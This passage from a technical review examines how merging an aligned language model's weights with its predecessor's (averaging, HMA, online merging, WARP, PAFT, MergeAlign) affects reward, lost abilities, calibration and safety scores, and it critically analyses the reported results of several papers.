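Lin and colleagues argue that averaging the weights from before and after alignment can help because the two models rely on partly different features of the input. For example, a classifier might recognise a dog by its shape or its texture, and a model that uses both is less likely to fail when one of them is misleading.

They make this precise with two simple classifiers. Each uses n features, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. If both classifiers work on the same set of classes, the accuracies are

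single model: F( (1 − p) · √n )

averaged model: F( (1 − p) · √( 2n² / (n + n_o) ) )

where F is an increasing function. The averaged model therefore performs like a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. With n = 8, that is 16 features if the classifiers share none, about 10.7 if they share four, and 8 if they share all of them, in which case averaging gains nothing. It also gains nothing if the two tasks have no classes in common.

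To apply this to alignment, Lin and colleagues treat the old model as specialised in language tasks and the aligned model as specialised in earning reward. The theory is heavily simplified, covering only one layer, an equal average, and tasks that share either all their classes or none. The predicted gain is smallest when the models share most of their features, which is probably the case here because the aligned model was trained from the old one. The theory also predicts that averaging never makes either task worse in the two cases it covers, whereas real averaging lowers the reward once the old model's share is large enough. It therefore offers a reason for the gains but doesn't explain the trade-off.

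### Averaging some layers more than others

The theory predicts that averaging will help more in a network's lower layers, near the input, than in its upper layers. The lower layers represent simple features such as word meanings, which are useful for almost any task, so tasks look more alike there.

Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into lower, middle and upper thirds. They averaged one third with its weights from before alignment and left the other two as aligned. Averaging the lower third improved both reading comprehension and reward, a result they call "magical". Both also improved in models aligned with DPO and PPO.

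This fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because alignment may have made changes in the lower layers that served neither goal, and averaging would then help by partly undoing them. Fully restoring the lower third to its old weights would help to separate the explanations. A mixture should beat both the old and the new weights if diversity matters, but the old weights should do best if the changes were useless.

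The finding led to heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), which gives each third of the model its own ratio while holding the mean of the three at a chosen value. Lin and colleagues collect about 2,000 high-reward answers from the aligned model, then adjust the ratios to make the merged model as likely as possible to produce them. This search uses no data on the abilities they want to keep, so they rely on the fixed mean to hold forgetting at roughly the level of plain averaging.

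HMA gave a better trade-off than plain averaging after rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Dividing the network into six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward. Lin and colleagues also used AdaMerging, an earlier method, to learn a ratio for each of the 26 layers from labelled reading examples. The resulting model did poorly on common sense, so ratios tuned to protect one ability may not protect another.

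### What does a ratio of 0.2 mean?

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, α is the aligned model's share of the merge (λ in the earlier merging formula), and their appendix uses the same convention. The recommended merge would therefore give the unaligned model four fifths of the weight, and it would be surprising if it lost no reward.

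Lin and colleagues' results fit better if α is the pre-alignment model's share. Rewards rose from roughly 5 before alignment to 7 after it, so if α were the aligned model's share, low ratios should give rewards near 5. Both the final paper and an earlier version show HMA with ratios from 0.1 to 0.6, and in the final paper's main plot these models all have rewards between 6 and 7. Another plot, with base ratios of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, covers only rewards from 6.6 to 7.0.

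The recommendation therefore most likely means 20% of the earlier model and 80% of the aligned one, or λ = 0.8 in the notation used here. The ratios the researchers set by hand also support this reading. They gave the lower layers an α at least as high as the upper layers', which is a natural choice after the layer experiment if α is the earlier model's share. This is still an inference, so it makes sense for anyone copying the setting to try both 0.2 and 0.8.

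### Results on Zephyr

Lin and colleagues also tested HMA, with α = 0.2, on two public 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral-7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma (based on Gemma-7B). The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, % | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
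| Reading, F1 | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense, % | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation, BLEU | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, but most of the gains are small. The 1.2-point rise in Zephyr-7B-β's win rate amounts to about ten of the test's 805 requests, and sampling error alone is about one point. Merging does not appear to have noticeably harmed the win rate, but the rise is weak evidence that merging improved it.

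The table also omits the models from before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the lost ability came back. It leaves out plain averaging too, because the researchers had a limited GPT-4 quota. In a separate test on Zephyr-7B-β, judged by an open preference model, HMA did better than plain averaging.

### Does a single merge give up too much reward?

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that merging once after training restores abilities but loses too much of the reward gained from alignment. The Alibaba team trained two of the company's Qwen1.5 models and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, then merged each trained model with its starting model. For DARE and TIES, they measured both models' changes from the pretrained base model, which gave them two task vectors to combine.

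In the next table, "tests" is the average over seven categories: mathematics, code, instruction following, reading, knowledge, tool use and code-switching (how often a model avoids slipping into the wrong language). AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for length. OnDARE and OnTIES are the team's own methods.

| Method | Qwen 1.8B: tests | Qwen 1.8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen 7B: tests | Qwen 7B: AlpacaEval | Llama 8B: tests | Llama 8B: AlpacaEval |
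|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 41.8 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 10.7 | 57.7 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 41.8 | 4.8 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 58.0 | 24.1 |
| Plain average | 42.0 | 3.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 24.1 |
| DARE | 42.0 | 4.1 | 58.6 | 10.1 | 58.5 | 24.3 |
| TIES | 41.7 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 24.3 |
| OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.8 | 59.5 | 11.9 | 59.3 | 25.7 |
| OnTIES | 42.1 | 4.9 | 58.9 | 12.6 | 58.0 | 24.9 |

(The paper's two main tables swap the last AlpacaEval figures for OnDARE and OnTIES on Llama. The values here follow its text.)

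On both Qwen models, plain averaging removed the entire AlpacaEval gain from DPO. On Llama, no merge lowered the AlpacaEval score, but plain averaging lowered the test average by 1.2 points. The claim that merging trades reward for ability therefore holds for the Qwen models but not for Llama.

These experiments are also a weak test of recovery, because DPO caused no overall loss, only drops in individual categories. On the smaller Qwen model, tool use fell from 70.8 to 67.5, and plain averaging brought it back to 70.5. On the larger Qwen model, code-switching fell from 75.0 to 71.7. Plain averaging raised it only to 72.5, while DARE raised it to 77.0. Merging did reverse some of the losses, but how much depended on the method and the category.

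Lu and colleagues expect little more from a single merge, since a merged model will rarely beat both of its parents at everything. But Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report that interpolation consistently produces models more accurate than either parent and substantially restores calibration.

### Merging at every update

Lu and colleagues' alternative is to merge during DPO instead of after it. OnDARE works as follows:

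1. Before training, it subtracts the pretrained base model's weights from those of the model from which DPO starts. The difference, τ, is what instruction training changed.
2. At each step, the standard optimiser, Adam, computes an update Δ from the preference data.
3. OnDARE keeps a random share p of the entries in Δ and in τ, and sets the others to zero.
4. It adds both to the current weights:

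θ_new = θ + (1 − α) · drop(Δ) + α · drop(τ)

OnTIES keeps the largest entries instead of random ones. It adds Δ and τ where they have the same sign and uses only the larger where their signs differ.

At each step, both methods add a little more of the change that instruction training made. Despite the name, neither averages the current model with the old one. Lu and colleagues first tried merging the model's entire accumulated change at every step, which is closer to ordinary merging, but training was unstable.

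Each update adds only a tiny fraction, α, of the change made by instruction training. The best test average came with α = 5 × 10⁻⁷. If instruction training changed a parameter by 0.004 and Adam now proposes to change it by −0.000001, the merged update is −0.000000998, a difference of 0.2%. One pass over the 61,000 training pairs takes about 480 updates, which together add at most 0.024% of the original instruction-training change.

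The equation alone doesn't explain why the method works, because it is hard to see how such a small push could produce the reported gains. OnDARE also randomly drops most of each update, and training stayed stable even when the optimisers dropped 99.95% of it. This dropping may not fully explain the gains either, since ChildTuning drops updates in the same way without adding the push, and its test averages were 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than OnDARE's. It is also unclear why the average on the small Qwen model fell to 39.2 at the weakest merging setting, when ChildTuning, which is the same method with α = 0, scored 42.1. Different learning rates or dropping rates could account for this.

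OnDARE beat ordinary DPO on the test average for all three models, by 0.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points. On Llama, about 70% of that gain came from the code-switching test, where 16 more of 244 replies stayed in the right language. Llama's mathematics and knowledge scores barely changed, and its code score fell by 1.3. On the larger Qwen model, code-switching accounted for more than half of the gain. These improvements are useful in a chat model but are poor evidence that OnDARE protects knowledge or arithmetic.

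The gains in preference are clearer on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, than on AlpacaEval. OnDARE scored 0.24, 0.12 and 0.19 higher than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, where inconsistent judging produces a standard deviation of about 0.05. On AlpacaEval the standard deviation is about 0.5, and only Llama's gain of 1.6 points is clearly larger than that.

Lu and colleagues also tested less frequent merging, at intervals of 5 to 200 steps. At longer intervals, MT-Bench scores fell towards those of ordinary DPO, while the test average declined less. Frequent merging seems to matter more for gaining reward than for retaining abilities, the opposite of what one would expect from a method meant to reduce forgetting.

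Merging helped most when the KL penalty was weak. At DPO's usual β of 0.1, OnTIES and ordinary training gave similar results on the larger Qwen model. At β = 0.001, ordinary training lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.97 before DPO to 6.25, while OnTIES kept it above 6.9. Results with other losses were mixed. OnTIES raised the test average from 58.3 to 59.3 with KTO but lowered it from 58.1 to 57.3 with IPO.

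The method also needs the pretrained base model and enough memory to hold τ throughout training. A single merge needs neither, and anyone with the checkpoints from before and after alignment can do it after training.

### Alternating between training and merging

A third approach merges weights between periods of training. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it in *WARP* (2024), training Gemma 7B by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Each iteration has three stages.

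In the training stage, two copies of the model learn separately from the same prompts in different orders. The KL penalty measures each copy's departure from a moving average of its own past weights, instead of from the SFT model:

θ_avg ← (1 − μ) · θ_avg + μ · θ

With μ = 0.01, the starting weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps. The reference lags behind the model, so the penalty restrains sudden changes but allows gradual ones. With a fixed reference, a strong penalty soon stopped the reward from rising, and with no penalty the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. Fu and Xue similarly use an averaged reference for repeated DPO rounds.

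The next stage combines the two copies by spherical interpolation. Ramé and colleagues apply it to the task vectors instead of the full weights. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the arc and the straight line between them differ clearly. The plain average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either. Spherical interpolation keeps the full length by multiplying each vector by 0.71 instead of 0.5. The merged model had a higher reward than either copy and a slightly higher KL divergence. Plain averaging lowered the divergence but improved the reward less.

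The last stage moves the merged model back towards the start of the iteration, usually keeping only 30% of the change:

θ_next = 0.7 · θ_start + 0.3 · θ_merged

The next iteration begins from θ_next, which is computed by the same operation as averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment. Ramé and colleagues found that this operation reduces the KL divergence proportionally more than it reduces the reward.

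A standard approximation, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out for a related method with a moving reference, suggests why. For a small change δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F δ

where the matrix F measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in each direction. If only a share λ of the change remains, the divergence shrinks to λ² of its value. The gain in reward, for small changes, shrinks roughly to λ. Keeping 30% of the change would thus keep about 30% of the reward gain but only 9% of the divergence. Alignment often changes a model too much for the approximation to be exact, and stopping training early also shortens the change. However, the averaged models in WARP had a better balance of reward and divergence than any checkpoint from the training runs that produced them.

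Repeating the three stages improved WARP's answers up to the third iteration, but not beyond it. On a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better" and 1 means "better", WARP scored 0.13 against Mixtral, a larger open-weight model, after one iteration and 0.18 after three. A model trained once with the moving reference scored 0.07. Three iterations took about 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for a single standard run, so part of the advantage may come from the additional training.

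Ramé and colleagues measure forgetting by KL divergence from the SFT model. Later experiments on other models showed that divergence predicts lost abilities only loosely, so a good balance of reward and divergence does not guarantee that arithmetic or knowledge survives. Ramé and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks on the model from the third iteration, which scored 66.8 on GSM8K, 57.6 on MMLU and 50.0 on HumanEval, compared with 55.6, 56.4 and 46.9 for Google's own Gemma 7B chat release.

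Those results are good, but they compare WARP with a chat release that was trained separately. The benchmark table doesn't include the SFT model WARP started from or a single reinforcement-learning run without merging, so the merging may have preserved abilities, or the SFT model may already have been strong.

### Training SFT and DPO side by side

All of these methods align a model that has already been through SFT. *PAFT* (2024) instead trains one copy of the pretrained model with SFT and another with DPO, then merges the two. Neither stage can overwrite the other during training, so any conflict between them arises in the merge. To reduce these conflicts, PAFT adds a penalty to SFT that pushes many of its weight changes to zero, so fewer parameters change in both copies. TIES is useful here because it resolves the remaining disagreements in sign between the two task vectors.

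On Mistral-7B, the model merged from SFT and DPO training averaged 0.652 over six benchmarks, more than 2% above both DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO. DPO alone improved on the base model's average, but SFT alone did not. The usual sequence of SFT and then DPO therefore appears to lose some of the benefit the two could provide.

But PAFT is compared with the pretrained model, and an average over six benchmarks can rise while one ability declines. The result supports merging as a way to combine two kinds of training, but it does not show that averaging can restore abilities a model has already lost. PAFT also requires both sets of training data and has to begin before either stage, so it cannot be used to recover lost arithmetic ability in a finished chat model that someone has downloaded.

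## Why does merging help some models and harm others?

Two recent studies of merging a model with its predecessor reached opposite conclusions, but their results conflict less than the conclusions do, because the two groups used different kinds of tests and counted losses differently. Hu and colleagues found blends of base and instruct models that outperformed both original models, while Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting.

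Hu and colleagues compared the released base and instruct versions of models from three families, so the differences reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, not just preference optimisation. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro in per cent and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct | Error, base | Error, instruct |
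|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 37.7 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy fell in four of the eight pairs, but calibration got worse in all of them. The instruct models were far more confident than the base models but not much more accurate. On GPQA, the Gemma base models gave their chosen option an average probability of about 40%. The Gemma instruct models gave theirs over 90%, although only about a third of their answers were right.

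### Blends that beat both parents

Hu and colleagues merged each pair of base and instruct models at nine ratios, mainly by spherical interpolation (SLERP). The best Gemma-3-12B blend contained 40% of the instruct model and scored 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, 4.4 points above the instruct model and 1.9 above the base model. The best 27B blend used equal shares and scored 51.9%, 4.1 points above the instruct model and 2.5 above the base model. Both blends had a calibration error of 0.22, less than half that of the instruct models. MMLU-Pro is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain these gains. Picking the best of nine ratios did not create them either, since neighbouring ratios gave similar scores.

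Merging improved Gemma-3-4B by less than one point over the instruct model, and the best ratio was harder to predict. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes more effective and more robust as models grow. The Qwen results don't support a steady trend, because the best blend beat the instruct model by 1.3 points at 1.5B, 5.1 at 3B and 2.8 at 7B. The Qwen models also did best with 70% to 90% of the instruct model, so the paper's suggested default of equal shares does not suit every family. Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing on MMLU-Pro. Its best GPQA score of 33.0% was 1.5 points above the better parent, which is within sampling error on a test with a few hundred questions.

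A blend can also beat both parents on one test and do much worse than the instruct model on another. The next table shows the equal blends. MATH here includes only the hardest level of a set of competition problems.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Change from better parent | Calibration error | IFEval, instruct | IFEval, blend | MATH, instruct | MATH, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 | +0.8 | 0.27 | 70.4 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 21.9 |
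| Gemma-3-12B | 44.1 | +1.7 | 0.27 | 77.1 | 47.5 | 55.8 | 43.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.9 | +2.5 | 0.22 | 80.6 | 51.9 | 63.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.0 | +0.3 | 0.11 | 41.2 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.4 | +3.6 | 0.12 | 58.0 | 39.4 | 37.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | +1.9 | 0.15 | 71.4 | 51.4 | 49.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | −1.2 | 0.05 | 73.0 | 23.7 | 19.9 | 11.5 |

Replacing Gemma-3-12B's instruct model with this blend would raise MMLU-Pro by about 4 points but lower IFEval by about 30 and MATH by about 13. Few users of a chat model would accept that. A smaller share of the base model can work better. With 10% of the base model, Gemma-3-27B still beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, kept its full MATH score and lost only 3 points on IFEval. (The developers of SmolLM3, an open-weight model, chose the same 90–10 split for one of their merges.) But on Llama-3.1-8B, the same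 10% lowered IFEval from 73.0 to 39.2.

Blending had benefits beyond accuracy. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers in surveys and experiments, the best blend scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model. If overconfidence is the only problem, a simpler remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a constant before they become probabilities. Hu and colleagues object that this needs labelled examples for each task and cannot change which answer ranks first, but they report no test comparing it with blending.

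### A suspicious last step

Some scores change abruptly when the instruct model's share of the merge goes from 90% to 100%. Llama's calibration error on MMLU-Pro stays between 0.05 and 0.06 at every share up to 90%, then jumps to 0.19 at 100%. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy climbs from 32.1% to 37.8% as the instruct share rises to 90%, then drops to 32.8% at 100%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction training leaves a model in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights alter its behaviour quickly, and that merging moves it to a flatter region. If so, a small step in the opposite direction from merging should also alter its behaviour quickly. They took such steps with Gemma-3-12B by exaggerating the change that instruction training had made. The calibration error rose by 0.10 between 90% and 100% of that change, but by only 0.015 between 100% and 110%. At 200%, however, IFEval fell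 to 10.3 and MATH to 0.6.

A difference in test conditions could also produce a jump at exactly 100%, for example if the released models used a chat template and the blends did not. The IFEval scores are another reason to suspect the testing. Linear and spherical merges of a close pair have nearly identical weights, and the two Qwen2.5-7B merges with 60% of the instruct model scored 45.6% and 45.5% on MMLU-Pro. On IFEval, however, the linear merge scored 32.7 and the spherical one 53.4. Part of the measured loss in instruction following, and part of the recovered calibration, may therefore not come from the weights. Passing the unmerged models through the same merging software and retesting them would show whether this is the case.

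### Merges that changed one answer in five

Harmon and colleagues compared the answers of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models question by question. In two pairs, the later models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, are Qwen2.5-Instruct after supervised training on long worked-out reasoning. The appendix describes the third pair as involving a merge of general Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-Coder, but the accuracies match those the paper gives elsewhere for the base and instruct versions of Coder, so it was probably a base–instruct merge like those of Hu and colleagues.

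Accuracy in the table is corrected for guessing. Forgetting refers to questions that the later model answered correctly but the merged model gets wrong, and backward transfer refers to the reverse. The ratio is the earlier model's share of the merge, according to the paper's formula.

| Later model | Merge and ratio | Accuracy, later model | Accuracy, merge | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
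| Coder | Linear, 0.2 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Coder | Linear, 0.8 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Coder | SLERP, 0.2 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
| Coder | SLERP, 0.8 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 15.3 | 7.5 |
| OpenThinker | Linear, 0.2 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| OpenThinker | Linear, 0.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| OpenThinker3 | Linear, 0.2 | 66.7 | 24.9 | 33.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenThinker3 | Linear, 0.8 | 63.8 | 31.7 | 28.0 | 4.0 |

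OpenThinker3 performed far worse after merging. Its merges repeated words or phrases and usually gave no final answer. Corrected accuracy in mathematics fell from 81.1% to 12.6% in one merge and 27.0% in another.

Harmon and colleagues report that even small shares of the base model harmed Coder. Both SLERP merges did lose accuracy, but the linear merge at 0.2 had a slightly higher average than the later model. Individual scores changed much more than the average. Mathematics fell from 58.9% to 45.0%, while language rose from 29.4% to 39.1% and culture from 37.8% to 46.8%. The equal blends of Hu and colleagues also scored higher on knowledge and lower on mathematics.

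Repeated sampling alone causes some flips. INTELLECT-2, one of the models in the study, apparently changed very little in training but still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. A 7-billion-parameter model may be noisier, but noise at INTELLECT-2's level could not account for most of the flips in the table.

Harmon and colleagues describe OpenThinker's gain from merging as marginal, which seems too harsh. The merge at 0.8 scored 67.3%, beating both OpenThinker (60.0%) and Qwen2.5-Instruct (66.1%). It also reduced forgetting on liberal-arts questions, where OpenThinker had lost 15.8% of all answers relative to Qwen2.5-Instruct and the merge lost only 3.7%. In mathematics, the merge scored 70.1%, keeping most of the improvement from 65.3% to 72.1% that came from reasoning training. Merging is meant to produce this result, but it did so in only one of the three pairs.

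### When can two networks be averaged?

There is no general reason to expect that averaging the weights of two working networks will produce a working network. In an invented example, network A has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the output 3h₁ + h₂. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, h₁ = x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and the output h₁ + 3h₂. Both compute 3x₁ + x₂. But averaging their weights makes each hidden unit (x₁ + x₂)/2 and the output 2h₁ + 2h₂, so the merged network computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ instead.

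Linear mode connectivity is the condition that rules this out. Two networks have it if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. Crisostomi gives the usual measure, the loss barrier, for two networks with similar losses:

barrier = max over λ of L( (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B ) − ½ · ( L(θ_A) + L(θ_B) )

If the two networks have losses of 0.50 and 0.54, their average loss is 0.52. If the highest loss on the line between them is 0.61, the barrier is the difference, 0.09. When the barrier is zero, no merge on the line has a higher loss than the average of the two networks' losses.

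Networks that start from the same trained checkpoint usually keep their hidden units in the same order, which makes it possible to average their weights. Crisostomi describes experiments on image models in which Frankle and others trained two copies of one network on the same data in different random orders. If the copies separated after a short period of shared training, there was no significant barrier on the straight line between the finished networks. An aligned model and its predecessor have shared far more training than those copies had. But Frankle's copies learned the same task, and alignment changes the task, so the result does not guarantee that an aligned model will merge well with its predecessor.

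The same pair of models can also be connected on one test and not on another. The equal blend of Qwen2.5-7B's base and instruct models scored 28.7% on MATH, below its parents' average of 35.8%, but beat both parents on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-3-12B's equal blend scored above its parents' average on both tests. These comparisons use accuracy, which is only a rough substitute for loss. OpenThinker3 and its partner have a severe barrier between them despite sharing a starting model, so a common origin does not guarantee that two models are connected.

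### What could explain the disagreement?

Harmon and colleagues point out that they merged only two checkpoints, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more. The number of checkpoints cannot be the main reason, because Hu and colleagues also merged only two, as did Lin and colleagues in their work on the alignment tax.

Distance between the weights is a more plausible explanation. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints had drifted further apart than is typical in merging research, but they report no distances. The two OpenThinker models allow an indirect test, since both started from Qwen2.5-Instruct. OpenThinker was trained on about 114,000 examples and OpenThinker3 on about 1.2 million, and OpenThinker3 was the one that collapsed. Still, the merge at 0.8 should apply only a fifth of OpenThinker3's changes to a working model, so it is surprising that the merge destroyed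 that model. Exaggerating Gemma-3-12B's instruction training by a fifth lowered its MMLU-Pro score by only about 3 points. A technical fault in the merge is possible, and running the parent models through the merging software and then testing them would help check for one here too.

Differences in how the models had to answer probably explain much of the disagreement. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, so it didn't have to write anything. Harmon and colleagues made it write out its reasoning and finish with a line in a fixed format. Small faults add up over a long answer. A model with a 0.01% chance of going irreversibly wrong at each token would complete 82% of 2,000-token answers, but one with a 0.1% chance would complete only 14%. A merged model could therefore have more knowledge than its parents and still fail to finish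 an answer. IFEval and MATH also require written answers, and the blends of Hu and colleagues lost the most on those tests. Merging doesn't always harm performance on long answers, though, since the OpenThinker merge improved while writing out its reasoning.

The two groups also measured the effects of merging differently. Hu and colleagues report average accuracy, which can rise by 4.4 points even when the merged model gets many questions wrong that it previously got right. OpenThinker's best merge gained correct answers on 12.1% of questions and lost them on 6.6%. This is a clear success in average accuracy but counts as moderate forgetting by the standard of Harmon and colleagues.

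### Adding alignment to a specialist

Merging can also combine models that developers trained separately from the same base. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, used it to make specialist models safer. Their method, MergeAlign, adds two task vectors to the base model θ:

θ_merged = θ + (θ_domain − θ) + (θ_aligned − θ)

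The domain models are versions of Llama-3-8B trained further in medicine or finance, and the aligned model is Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows average scores on five tests in each field and the percentage of safe replies to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions.

| Model | Medical tests | Safe replies | Financial tests | Safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
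| Llama-3-8B base | 51.6 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Domain model | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| Domain model after ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 | 74.1 | 83.7 |
| SLERP of domain and instruct | 62.2 | 95.5 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign matched the instruct model's safety and kept nearly all of the domain model's average score. The comparison with ORPO is unfairly favourable to MergeAlign, because the ORPO runs used low-rank adapters and 7,000 preference examples, while MergeAlign benefits from all of Meta's alignment work. The financial average also hides opposite changes on individual tests. The score on ConvFinQA, which asks for calculations from company reports, fell from 74.4% to 67.6%, while the score on a test of sentiment in financial news rose from 65.6% to 74.3%.

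The method again worked poorly for mathematics when Thakkar and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5 models. The coding specialist became safer with little loss in coding, but the mathematics specialist got worse at both mathematics and safety. They suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The models may also have been incompatible. Harmon and colleagues limited Qwen2.5-Math to 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for other models, which may mean its developers set it up to encode word positions differently.

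Thakkar and colleagues also observe that the merged models are about equally far from both parent models, and suggest this as a reason for the good trade-off. This is a weak explanation because, under the merging formula, the distance from the merged model to the domain model is exactly the length of the alignment vector, and the distance to the aligned model is the length of the domain vector. Equal distances therefore show only that the two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts.

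### Merging several preferences

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked whether merging models from separate DPO runs works better than one run on all the data. They divided ten preference datasets into five groups by whether the labels concerned helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or two of these at once. They trained one model on each group and merged the five models. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their merging method, RESM, breaks each model's weight changes into components, drops the weaker ones and reduces the overlap between models.

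| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval-Plus | Honesty | SaladBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.2 | 60.0 | 28.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| One run, data mixed by rules of thumb | 41.7 | 60.2 | 34.2 | 62.0 | 81.1 |
| One run, conflicting data reduced | 44.5 | 60.5 | 33.2 | 62.1 | 81.9 |
| Plain average of five models | 45.5 | 60.7 | 31.1 | 60.6 | 81.5 |
| RESM | 45.0 | 60.9 | 32.5 | 61.5 | 84.3 |

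The plain weight average lost 0.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 4.5 for the simplest mixed run. But the five separate models had a mean score of 45.0 before merging, so the merged model barely improved on that. It avoided most of the loss because three of the five had lost no arithmetic ability.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, there was no loss for merging to prevent. MMLU stayed between 68.2 and 68.6 under every method, and the best mixed run averaged higher on the ability tests (60.4) than any merge (at most 59.9). Yang and colleagues still rank merging first, mainly because of OR-Bench, a test of refusals, where RESM raised the score from 27.0 to 69.3 and the best mixed run raised it to 50.1. Their results support merging for balancing several kinds of preference, but not clearly for protecting knowledge or arithmetic.

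### How long to train before merging

More training before a merge can help or harm, depending on the method. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters in five areas: mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. For each area, they found the number of training steps that minimised held-out loss and saved adapters at points from a quarter to five times that number. They then merged the five specialists at each point.

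Plain averaging worked best with specialists trained for less than the optimal time. At five times the optimal training time, accuracy on the four areas other than safety had fallen by 14 to 23 points on average, and by up to 45 in mathematics. TIES improved with overtraining and peaked 2.5 to 8.7 points above its score at the optimum. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesise that overtrained specialists carry more idiosyncratic changes, which plain averaging keeps and TIES filters out. In earlier experiments by Horoi and others with image and text-to-text models, overtraining harmed TIES as well.

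Kozodoi and colleagues also measured loss barriers between pairs of specialists. The barrier grew steadily with training, which supports the idea that drift makes averaging riskier, but it stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimum, a level they call moderate. If they measured loss in the usual units, a barrier of 0.35 would raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, by about 42%.

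When a model is merged with its own predecessor, TIES has no conflicting changes to resolve, so we should not conclude that the model needs overtraining first. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that linear, spherical and DARE–TIES merges gave similar accuracies on the knowledge tests.

### The safety cost of adding base weights

A base model has had little or no safety training, so merging it back in could undo some of the effects of alignment. Hu and colleagues measured this with ToxiGen, a test involving hateful statements about social groups, where higher scores are safer.

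| Share of instruct model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 60.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.0 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Adding 10% of the base model removed about two thirds of Gemma's safety gain and all of Qwen's. The abrupt last step appears here too, so the true loss may be smaller. Gemma's score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to the equal blend. A model that gave every statement the same verdict would produce such a constant score, so the test may not detect changes over that range.

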